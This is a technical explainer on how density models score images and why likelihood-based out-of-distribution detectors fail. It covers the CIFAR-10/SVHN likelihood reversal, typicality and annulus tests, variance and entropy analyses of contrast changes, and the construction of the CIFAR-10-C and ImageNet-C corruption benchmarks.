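# How contrast changes and image corruptions defeat out-of-distribution detectors based on likelihood

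## How a density model scores an image and how a detector uses the score

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Images from the same source are in-distribution (ID). A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will assign one of its animal or vehicle labels even to a picture of a house number, often with high confidence. A detector that runs before the classifier can reject such an input or pass it to a person.

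One long-standing detector design uses a density model, a generative model that learns a probability distribution over possible images from a collection of examples. The model assigns each new image a likelihood, and the detector flags images whose likelihood is low. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed a procedure of this kind for industrial uses of neural networks and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. The design is attractive because it doesn't require collecting out-of-distribution inputs in advance. As Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) point out in *WAIC, but Why?*, a classifier that separates normal from anomalous inputs must be trained on anomalies, which may be rare or unknown before deployment.

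The design ran into trouble in 2018, when researchers found that modern density models often give foreign images higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

### From an image to a likelihood

A density model treats an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has d = 3,072, and a grayscale image of 28×28 pixels has d = 784. The model is a function p(x) over all such lists that integrates to 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average log p(x) over the training images. Because the integral is fixed, raising the density in one region requires lowering it in another, which is why people expected unfamiliar images to score low. "Likelihood" here means log p(x), whether or not x resembles the training data.

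The integral of a density over a region gives the probability that a sample lands there. The density itself is not a probability and can exceed 1. A point can therefore have very high density while the region around it has almost no probability.

The experiments use three families of density model. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict each pixel value from the ones before it and multiply the predicted probabilities. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) pass the image through a compressed code and give a lower bound on log p(x). Normalizing flows compute log p(x) exactly, which makes them the easiest to analyse. The most widely used flow in this area is Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018).

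A flow is a function f that turns an image x into a latent vector z of the same length d. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give its defining property: f must be invertible, and both f and its inverse must be differentiable. The designer picks a simple distribution for z, usually a standard Gaussian (independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1). The change-of-variables formula then fixes the density of x:

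log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det df/dx|, where z = f(x)

For a standard Gaussian, the latent term log p(z) equals −½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π. It depends only on the norm of z and is highest at z = 0, falling as ‖z‖ grows.

The volume term, log |det df/dx|, measures how much f stretches a tiny region around x. Here df/dx is the d×d matrix of partial derivatives, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the region's volume grows. In one dimension, if f doubles distances near x, an interval of width 0.01 becomes one of width 0.02. Both intervals must hold the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z, and the volume term is log 2. An image can therefore have a high likelihood either because its latent vector is short or because f strongly stretches the region around it.

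Computing the determinant of a 3,072×3,072 matrix for every image would be slow, so flows consist of layers with simple determinants. A coupling layer splits its input in half and copies one half unchanged. A neural network takes the copied half as input and outputs a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The layer is easy to invert because the scales and shifts can be recomputed from the copied half. The layer's matrix of derivatives is triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Glow alternates such layers with a learned mixing of channels, and the log-determinants of all layers add up. The volume term differs between images because the network computes the scales from the image.

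### Dequantization and bits per dimension

Image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 integers, but a flow defines a density over all real numbers. A flow could therefore raise its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower and taller spikes of density on the integers, even if it modeled images no better.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain the usual remedy, dequantization, which adds an independent random number between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before the model receives the image. A value of 117 becomes some number between 117 and 118, so the data fill the gaps between integers and the model no longer gains likelihood by placing narrow spikes of density at the integers.

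Training on noisy images also raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the original integer images. The model gives an integer image x the probability Q(x), which is the integral of p(x + u) over all noise vectors u. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log p(x + u) over the noise is at most log Q(x). In base 2, −log Q(x) is the number of bits that a lossless compression scheme optimised for Q would use to encode the image.

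Researchers report the result as bits per dimension (BPD):

BPD = −log p(x) / (d · log 2)

Lower BPD means higher likelihood. The formula assumes pixel values from 0 to 256. Many programs first divide them by 256, which multiplies every density by 256 once per dimension. *Conditional Generative Modeling for Images, 3D Animations, and Video* (2023) derives the correction, which adds 8 bits per dimension. A model that treated all 256 values as equally likely would score exactly 8 BPD, which makes 8 a useful reference point.

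Small differences in BPD correspond to large differences in likelihood. For a 32×32 colour image, a gap of 0.01 BPD is about 21.29 nats (units of the natural logarithm), according to the appendix of *MixerFlow* (2023). Some autoregressive models assign probabilities directly to the 256 integers and need no noise. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) notes that their scores are comparable with those of continuous models that use uniform noise. *Jet* (2024), a flow built from transformers, still uses the same training objective and dequantization.

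### The likelihood threshold

The simplest detector computes log p(x) and flags the image if the value is below a threshold. A user can set the threshold on held-out familiar images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) credited this one-sided rule to Bishop, among others, and knew of no earlier density-threshold method that treated an abnormally high density as suspicious.

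Comparing detectors at one threshold can mislead, so most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen OOD input as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ID input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector rates the ID input as more anomalous more often than not.

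*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reported the result that started this subject. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and another on FashionMNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing). With each model, they scored the test images from its own dataset and an equal number of images from a different dataset. They used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) for the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST (handwritten digits) for the FashionMNIST model.

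| Glow trained on | Test images | BPD | Bits per image (BPD × d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | about 10,640 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 | about 7,340 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 | about 2,320 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 | about 1,440 |

In both cases the out-of-distribution images score better by more than one bit per dimension. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN the gap is about 3,300 bits (2,300 nats) per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sits to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. The model also fits CIFAR-10 well. It was a reduced Glow that fitted on a single graphics processor, but its 3.46 BPD on CIFAR-10 is close to the 3.35 that Kingma and Dhariwal reached at full size. A Glow trained on SVHN itself scores 2.057 BPD on SVHN test images, only about a third of a bit per dimension better than the model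 trained on CIFAR-10.

PixelCNN and VAE models trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to their training data, and those trained on FashionMNIST did the same with MNIST. Glow models trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, both assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN too. The error depends on which dataset in a pair the model is trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues found that even graying an image raises its likelihood.

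Choi and colleagues independently observed the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN and measured its AUROC. Using the likelihood from a single Glow as the score, they got 7.5%, which means the SVHN house number received a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph in more than nine out of ten pairs. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise that figure to 92.5%, but it would lower the same model's AUROC from 75.6% to 24.4% on CelebA and from 93.8% to 6.2% on a 32×32 version of ImageNet. No one-sided threshold on this likelihood therefore handles all three out-of-distribution datasets.

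### The typical set

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher density to house numbers than to its own training images, yet its samples never look like house numbers. This can happen in high dimensions, for example with a standard Gaussian.

The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is highest at the origin, but random draws almost never land near it because the region around it has so little volume. The squared length of a draw is the sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it is close to d, and the length is close to √d. For d = 3,072, the length is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so practically every draw lands in a thin shell, or annulus, at that distance from the origin. The log-density at the origin is higher than on the shell by d/2, here 1,536 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian centred on a uniformly gray image,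 which has the highest density even though samples almost never resemble it.

The shell is the Gaussian's typical set. In general, a distribution's typical set is defined using its entropy H, the average of −log p(x) over draws from the distribution. A sequence of m independent draws is in the typical set if its average −log p(x) is within a small margin ε of H. The probability that a sequence is in the set approaches 1 as m grows. For a single draw from the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½|d − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius √d.

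### Two tests that look in both directions

The typicality test applies this definition to a trained model. It takes a batch of m images and computes

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|

and it flags the batch if the result exceeds ε. An unusually high average likelihood therefore counts against a batch as much as an unusually low one. Two quantities need estimating. For H, Nalisnick and colleagues used the average of −log p(x) over the training images, which worked markedly better in their trials than an average over samples from the model. For ε they drew many batches of size m from held-out ID images, with replacement, computed the statistic for each, and took the value that 99% of the batches stayed below. The procedure works for any model whose likelihood one can compute or approximate.

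The test works much better on larger batches. The likelihoods of single images vary widely, so the histograms of two datasets can overlap even when their averages differ. The average over m images varies less as m grows. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 14% of MNIST batches of two and 100% of batches of ten.

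These figures are for group detection, which means deciding whether a whole batch of images is out of distribution. Single-image detection is the same decision for one image. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020) caution in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* that the two problems differ, because a group can be anomalous even when each of its members looks normal. A service that receives one picture at a time from each of many users has no natural batch to average over.

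The annulus test works on single images and needs a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution. It maps the image to z and measures how far ‖z‖ is from √d. In effect, it is a typicality test that uses the latent term, whose entropy is known from the Gaussian, and ignores the volume term. With their CIFAR-10 Glow, Choi and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 74.4% against SVHN, compared with 7.5% for the plain likelihood. The test reached only 22.9% against CelebA and 12.3% against the small ImageNet images.

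Part of the difficulty is that the trained flow did not map images onto the shell of radius 55.4 that the theory predicts. The latent vectors of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA had average lengths between 42 and 54. Even the familiar images were off the shell, and an AUROC below 50% means that the foreign images tended to lie nearer to it.

Nalisnick and colleagues got similarly uneven results with a version of the annulus test for batches, whose margin they set on held-out images. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images, while the typicality test on log p(x) flagged all of them. With the Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, it missed every MNIST batch but caught 96% of two-image batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in varied typefaces. The typicality test caught 8% of those NotMNIST batches. They suggest that the volume term in the full likelihood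 contains information that the latent length lacks.

Both tests reduce an image or a batch to one number and accept it if that number is near the expected value, so they miss foreign images that also score near that value. When the foreign images come from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10 with more classes, the typicality test flags only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch. The test has more trouble with Glow trained on CelebA, whose likelihood histograms for faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peak at nearly the same value. The test statistic was smaller for the foreign images than for held-out faces, so no threshold on it can reject the foreign images and keep the faces. That overlap was unintended, but Zhang and colleagues later showed that one can produce it deliberately and defeat both tests.

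## What a contrast change does to the likelihood

Changing the contrast of an image multiplies each pixel's distance from a middle value by a constant:

x′ = m + k(x − m)

A contrast change replaces each pixel value x with x′ = m + k(x − m), where m is the middle value and k is the contrast factor. With m = 128 and k = 0.5, a value of 200 becomes 164 and a value of 56 becomes 92. Factors below 1 move the values toward gray, with k = 0 giving a uniform image, and factors above 1 spread them out. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses S-C(k) for a dataset S with its contrast changed by a factor k, so SVHN-C(2.0) is the set of house numbers at double contrast.

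The middle value can be a fixed gray, usually 128, or the image's own mean, which many image-editing libraries use. Scaling around a fixed gray changes the variation within each image and also the difference in brightness between a dark photograph and a bright one. Scaling around the image's own mean keeps its average brightness the same, so only the variation within the image changes.

Saving the result as an 8-bit image clips and rounds the pixel values. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. At k = 2 around 128, only original values from 64 to 191 avoid clipping. A value of 200, for example, would become 272 and is stored as 255. Rounding merges nearby values, so at k = 0.3 the 256 possible values are reduced to 77. Apart from clipping and rounding, a change with k above 0 is reversible, and people can read a house number at many different contrasts, but the likelihood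 still changes by thousands of bits per image.

### Variance and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues worked out when a foreign distribution q gets a higher average likelihood than the training distribution, p*. They started by approximating the model's log-density near a reference image x₀ with a second-order Taylor expansion:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½(x − x₀)ᵀA(x − x₀)

The vector g holds the slopes of log p at x₀, and the d×d matrix A holds its second derivatives, or curvature. Averaging this expression over q, averaging it again over p*, and subtracting cancels log p(x₀). What remains is

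gᵀ(mean of q − mean of p*) + ½ Tr[A(Σq − Σp*)]

where Σq and Σp* are the covariance matrices of the two distributions around x₀, and the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two distributions have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the first part vanishes. The difference in average log-likelihood is then about

½ Tr[A(Σq − Σp*)]

With a single pixel, this is half the curvature times the difference in variance. A log-density curves downward around a peak, so its curvature there is negative. If q has the smaller variance, its images lie closer to the peak. The difference in variance is then also negative, so the product is positive and q gets the higher average likelihood.

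Changing a dataset's contrast by scaling it around its mean by a factor k turns its covariance Σ into k²Σ. Its average log-likelihood therefore changes by about ½(k² − 1) Tr[AΣ], where A is the Hessian of log p. If log p curves downward in the directions in which the images vary, the trace is negative, so lowering the contrast raises the likelihood and increasing the contrast lowers it.

Applying the formula to CIFAR-10 and SVHN requires the curvature of a trained model, which the volume term of an ordinary Glow makes hard to calculate. That term also seemed to be why SVHN received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. When Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-likelihoods from their Glow trained on CIFAR-10 into a latent term and a volume term, SVHN had a slightly lower latent term than CIFAR-10 but a much higher volume term. They therefore trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers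 shift values without scaling them. Its channel-mixing steps still stretch space, but by the same amount for every image. SVHN again received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, so the reversal doesn't depend on a volume term that varies between images.

In the constant-volume model, the volume term has no curvature. The latent term is a Gaussian log-density, −‖f(x)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where σ² is the variance of the latent distribution. The derivation treats f as having constant slopes that depend only on the channel-mixing weights. It also ignores correlations between pixels by treating both covariance matrices as diagonal. The trace then reduces to a sum over the three colour channels. Each channel contributes its difference in variance multiplied by α², where α depends on the mixing weights.

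The variances come directly from the images, with pixel values divided by 256 and the variances summed over all 1,024 positions:

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 variance | SVHN variance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

SVHN's predicted advantage in average log-likelihood is therefore

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / (2σ²)

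The three differences depend only on the datasets, and the weights enter the expression as squares, so no setting of the weights can reverse its sign. The expression is zero only if the latent variance is infinite or the mixing weights cancel out in every channel. A Laplace or logistic latent distribution would give the same sign, because its log-density is concave, like the Gaussian's. Further training or a different starting point shouldn't remove the advantage. Two experiments with the ordinary Glow agree with this. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged, and SVHN scored better than CIFAR-10 throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

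Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. The same reasoning fits the results from their Glow model trained on ImageNet, where likelihoods rise as variance falls, from ImageNet to the two CIFAR datasets to SVHN. It also fits the fact that the error occurs in only one direction, since swapping CIFAR-10 and SVHN reverses the sign of the variance difference. Zhang and colleagues later used variance to sort detection problems into two categories. Out-of-distribution datasets with smaller or similar variance to the training data tend to get higher or similar likelihoods, while those with larger variance tend to get lower ones. Changing a dataset's contrast can move it from one category to the other.

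The argument rests on several assumptions:

- **Equal means.** The average SVHN image differs from the average CIFAR-10 image by less than 38 gray levels at every position. That limit is still more than half of CIFAR-10's standard deviation, which is about 63 levels. Where the means differ, the slope term returns, and its sign depends on the model.
- **Local expansion.** A second-order approximation is reliable only near x₀. The mean of CIFAR-10 is a gray blur, and most photographs are far from it.
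- **Constant volume.** The sign result doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, whose coupling layers also scale values. Nalisnick and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't apply to the Glow models of Choi and colleagues for this reason.
- **Constant slopes.** In a real coupling layer, the shifts depend on the input, so the slopes of f vary from image to image even in the constant-volume model. "For any parameters" therefore means any parameters within the approximation.

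The analysis also predicts the direction of the likelihood gap but doesn't give a usable estimate of its size. Summed over the channels, SVHN's variance is 82% of CIFAR-10's, so its standard deviation is about 9% smaller. If all pixels were independent Gaussians, that difference would produce a gap of about 0.14 bits per dimension, but the measured gap is 1.075. Most of the gap must come from something other than the variances of individual pixels, and the obvious candidate is how well each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours.

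### Graying and constant images

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the variance explanation by moving pixel values toward 128, which lowers contrast. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. CIFAR-10 images therefore receive higher likelihoods after an edit that makes them less like the training set. Shrinking the variance of the latent vectors had the same effect.

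An image of one uniform value is the limit of this process. Earlier work on generative models had noticed that such images often get the highest likelihoods of all, and the Glow models showed the same pattern:

| Glow trained on | Test input | BPD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Every pixel 128 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | Every pixel 0 | 0.339 |
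| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Random pixels | 8.686 |

The random images have an even higher BPD than the 8 of a uniform model. For the clothing pictures, the best-scoring constant in the table is black, the colour of their backgrounds. The choice of m matters more for such datasets because pulling a black background toward 128 changes the mean brightness of the whole set as well as its variance, so the assumption of equal means no longer holds.

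The latent term can account for only part of the gray image's advantage. Moving a latent vector from the typical shell to the origin adds only 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, but the gray image scores 2.875 bits per dimension better than the average CIFAR-10 test image. The volume term must therefore account for at least three quarters of the gain if the photographs' latent vectors lie on the shell, and for more if they are shorter than the theory predicts, as Choi and colleagues found with their Glow model.

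A coupling layer can produce such a gain because its network computes the scales from the copied half of the image. Where the copied pixels are nearly equal, the remaining pixels probably have similar values, so the layer can concentrate density in a narrow range around those values, which raises the volume term. The network can learn this from the many flat skies and blurred backgrounds in the training photographs, and a uniform image is predictable in the same way everywhere.

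Models may also assign high likelihood to low-contrast images because low-contrast photographs really are more probable. *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021) varies contrast to make photographs more or less probable, from 0 (solid gray) through 1 (the original) to 2 (high contrast). It cites a 2006 study of natural images by Frazor and Geisler for the premise that low-contrast images are generally more likely, but it doesn't measure how likelihood changes with contrast. Large differences in probability between images also appear in models unlike Glow. In the diffusion-inspired model of *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated log-probabilities vary strongly between images but don't depend on which particular images the model was trained on.

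### Entropy and mismatch

A second account replaces variance with entropy, and it needs no expansion around a mean. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. For any distribution q of test images with a density of its own,

average of log p(x) over q = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which is the average of −log q(x) over images from q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over images from q. Adding the two definitions cancels log q(x) and leaves the average of −log p(x), which gives the identity. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same distribution.

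In terms of compression, the entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode images from q with the best possible code for q. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed with a code designed for p. The likelihood depends only on the total, so images from a dataset with low entropy can need many extra bits and still take fewer bits overall than the familiar images. They then get a higher likelihood, although people expected the extra bits to give them a lower one.

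Training a better model doesn't rule this out. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, write the familiar images' advantage in average log-likelihood as

KL(q‖p) − KL(p*‖p) + H(q) − H(p*)

Even a perfect model, for which KL(p*‖p) is zero, gives the foreign set a higher average log-likelihood if H(p*) exceeds H(q) by more than KL(q‖p). Kim and Yoon tested the effect of entropy by adding Gaussian noise only to SVHN. As they increased the noise, the likelihood ranking of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 reversed, and the detector eventually separated the two sets almost perfectly.

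An average alone is a poor guide to individual images, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem added a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality. Let μ be the foreign set's advantage in average log-likelihood, and let σ² be the sum of the variances of the log-likelihoods in the two sets. If μ is positive, the foreign image has the higher likelihood in at least a fraction 1 − σ²/μ² of random pairs with one image from each set. When μ is five times σ, that is at least 96% of pairs, so the AUROC is at most 4%.

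They didn't measure how much of the observed gap comes from each term, because entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues' BPD figures allow a rough split. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.057 BPD on SVHN, which is SVHN's entropy plus the model's misfit. If the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 has about the same misfit on CIFAR-10, subtracting the two scores roughly cancels the misfits and leaves the difference in entropy.

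| Figures in BPD | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | FashionMNIST and MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar set, under the Glow trained on it | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign set, under a Glow trained on the foreign set | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Foreign set, under the Glow trained on the familiar set | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Familiar set's extra entropy (row 1 − row 2) | 1.407 | 1.696 |
| Foreign set's penalty for the wrong model (row 3 − row 2) | 0.332 | 0.571 |
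| Foreign set's net advantage | 1.075 | 1.125 |

On these figures, the entropy difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about four times as large as the penalty for the wrong model. This ratio is uncertain because CIFAR-10 is probably harder to model than SVHN. If so, the CIFAR-10 Glow model has the larger misfit, and the true entropy difference is smaller than 1.407.

Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, but a detector often has to score a single image. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) connects the two through Shannon's source coding theorem, which sets a lower limit on the average length of a code. The paper defines an image's complexity as its code length divided by d. It argues that simple images should have high likelihoods, because efficient coding gives short codes to high-likelihood images. It also cites earlier work that estimated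 image complexity with the log-likelihood of independent component analysis, which is in effect a linear flow. The theorem concerns averages over images from the distribution the code was designed for. Extending it to images from other distributions requires assuming that a model trained on photographs has learned regularities, such as smoothness, that other simple images share.

A dataset that contains only the gray image has zero entropy, even after dequantization with uniform noise of width 1. The image's entire negative log-likelihood of 0.589 BPD, about 1,810 bits, is therefore mismatch. The model assigns the image a probability of roughly 2 to the power −1,810, so the image practically never appears among the model's samples.

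### How far a given factor moves the score

The entropy account also gives an estimate of the size of a contrast effect. Multiplying a continuous variable by k adds log k to its entropy, so scaling all d pixel values around a fixed gray adds d log k, or log₂ k bits per dimension. Scaling around the image's own mean leaves one of the d directions, the overall brightness, unchanged, so it adds (d − 1) log k. For a 32×32 colour image, the difference between the two is negligible.

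If the KL term stayed the same, doubling the contrast would add 1 BPD, halving it would subtract 1, and multiplying it by 0.3 would subtract 1.74. But the KL term generally changes too, as an example with one pixel shows.

Suppose the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and it fits the familiar data exactly. The foreign data are also Gaussian with mean 0, but their standard deviation is 0.5. After a contrast change by k around 0, their standard deviation is s = 0.5k. The expected cost, the average of −log p(x), is

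½ log 2π + s²/2 = 0.919 + s²/2 nats

The familiar data have s = 1 and cost 1.419 nats.

| Contrast factor k | Standard deviation s | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.918 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.318 | 1.044 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.419 | 0 | 1.419 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.112 | 0.807 | 2.919 |

At k = 1, the foreign pixel's expected negative log-likelihood is 0.375 nats lower than the familiar one's. The second-order formula gives the same difference, ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1), because the expansion is exact for a Gaussian. At k = 2 the two are equal. Each doubling of k adds 0.693 nats of entropy, but the negative log-likelihood rises by 0.375 nats between k = 1 and k = 2 and by 1.5 nats between k = 2 and k = 4. The first increase is smaller because the foreign data become more like the model's distribution, so the KL divergence falls and offsets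 part of the added entropy. Beyond k = 2 the data spread wider than the model's distribution, and the KL divergence grows. Each halving of the contrast lowers the negative log-likelihood by less than the one before, since it can't fall below 0.919 nats.

In this example, equal average log-likelihood at k = 2 means that the two distributions are identical. Images have thousands of dimensions, so two sets of images can have the same average log-likelihood but different distributions. House numbers at double contrast still differ from the familiar photographs, but their entropy and KL divergence can add up to the same total. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem noted that the typicality test can fail in such cases because it uses the entropy of the familiar data but not that of the incoming data.

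Image models can follow log₂ k more closely than the single Gaussian does, because the width of their predictions adapts to the image. An autoregressive model trained on both flat and busy photographs predicts a narrow range for the next pixel if the preceding pixels vary little, and a wide range if they vary a lot. Doubling an image's contrast roughly doubles the width of each prediction, which adds about one bit per pixel value. The volume term gives Glow a similar ability. The log₂ k estimate should therefore work best at contrasts that the training images cover well.

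SVHN's score under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 allows a rough check. SVHN averages 2.389 BPD and CIFAR-10 averages 3.464, a gap of 1.075. If the KL term doesn't change, doubling SVHN's contrast adds 1 bit per dimension and raises its score to 3.389, within 0.08 of CIFAR-10's. Closing the gap exactly would take a factor of 2 to the power 1.075, or 2.11, close to the 2.0 that Zhang and colleagues used to make the two histograms coincide. None of the papers makes this calculation. It uses only averages from one Glow, and the close agreement may be partly luck.

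Random images show that the estimate can be far off when the KL term changes. If their pixels are independent and spread evenly over all 256 values, their entropy is 8 BPD, and the KL term makes up the other 7.77 of the 15.773 BPD in the table above. Zhang and colleagues brought such images to the likelihood level of CIFAR-10 by scaling their contrast by a factor of 0.02. The log₂ k rule predicts a fall of 5.6 BPD, but the actual fall, from 15.8 to about 3.5, is 12.3 BPD. The other 6.7 BPD must come from a drop in the KL term. A model of photographs makes fairly narrow predictions, and full-contrast noise violates them at almost every pixel, while faint noise around a uniform gray stays much closer to them.

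Clipping limits the effect of raising the contrast. SVHN's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 58 levels. If they followed a Gaussian centered on 128, doubling the contrast around 128 would push about a quarter of them out of range. Doubling it around each image's own mean instead clips fewer pixels when much of the variation comes from some photographs being darker than others.

MNIST has very little room for a contrast increase, because most of its pixels are already black and the strokes are close to white. The gap of 1.125 BPD under the FashionMNIST Glow suggests that a factor of about 2.2 would close it. Zhang and colleagues used a factor of 10, which only lowered the typicality test's AUROC on batches of five images from 97.6% to 88.2%. This is probably due to clipping, since a larger factor changes nothing once the gray edges of a digit have turned black or white.

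Doubling the contrast of an 8-bit image around 128 turns each pixel value x into 2x − 128, which is always even. Apart from clipping, each old value maps to a different new value, so the entropy of the stored images doesn't change. The negative log-likelihood can still rise by about one bit per dimension, because a model with a smooth density gives even and odd values about the same probability, and so about half of the probability goes to values that never occur. This extra bit is part of the KL term unless the program scales the image after dequantization. In that case the added noise widens too, and the extra bit is part of the entropy.

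When k is below 1, rounding merges neighbouring values, and the entropy of whole-number images can't fall below zero, but the log₂ k rule has no lower limit. It gives SVHN 0.65 BPD at k = 0.3 and less than the uniform gray image's 0.589 BPD for any k under about 0.29. Nalisnick and colleagues found no input with a higher likelihood than a constant image, so the real curve has to flatten before it falls below 0.589 BPD.

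## How corrupted image sets are built and what they are used to test

Before a photograph reaches a detector, its contrast may change, the sensor may add noise, the lens may lose focus, and software may compress the file. Researchers test the effects of such changes by applying a fixed list of them to an existing test set, so that everyone works with the same altered images. The standard lists come from work on classifiers, which tested whether a model could still recognise, for example, a dog in a blurred photograph. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection adopted the same images but disagreed about what a detector should do with them.

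### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs from the ImageNet validation set. Programs apply 15 types of corruption to each photograph at five severities, producing 75 altered versions. The types fall into four families, and each family has one extra corruption outside the main benchmark.

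| Family | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the programs imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, and shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. Bit errors can cause impulse noise, which sets scattered pixel values to the minimum or maximum. Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption between images at the same severity, for example by giving each foggy photograph its own fog pattern.

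Researchers can use the extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter, to tune a model and check its progress, and keep the main 15 for the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the main 15, because a model trained on those corruptions would look more robust than it is.

The images in ImageNet-C are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with added Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts. These artifacts matter more for a density model than for most classifiers, because the likelihood depends on fine pixel detail. A study that computes likelihoods on the stored files therefore measures the combined effect of the corruption and the compression.

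CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and stores the results as arrays of pixel values. According to its download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. A program that reads only the first 10,000 images therefore tests only the mildest severity. The loader in detectors, a Python library, lists 19 corruption files, covering the 15 main types and the four extras, for a total of 950,000 images. At 3,072 bytes per image, that comes to 2.9 gigabytes, which matches the download size, so the files are not compressed.

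### What a severity number means

Each severity number selects a constant in the program, and the constants depend on the size of the image. yamle, another Python library, includes an adapted copy of the released code with these values:

| Corruption | Constant | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 to 5 | ImageNet-C, severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation c | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
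| Contrast | Factor k | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Defocus blur | Disk radius in pixels | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
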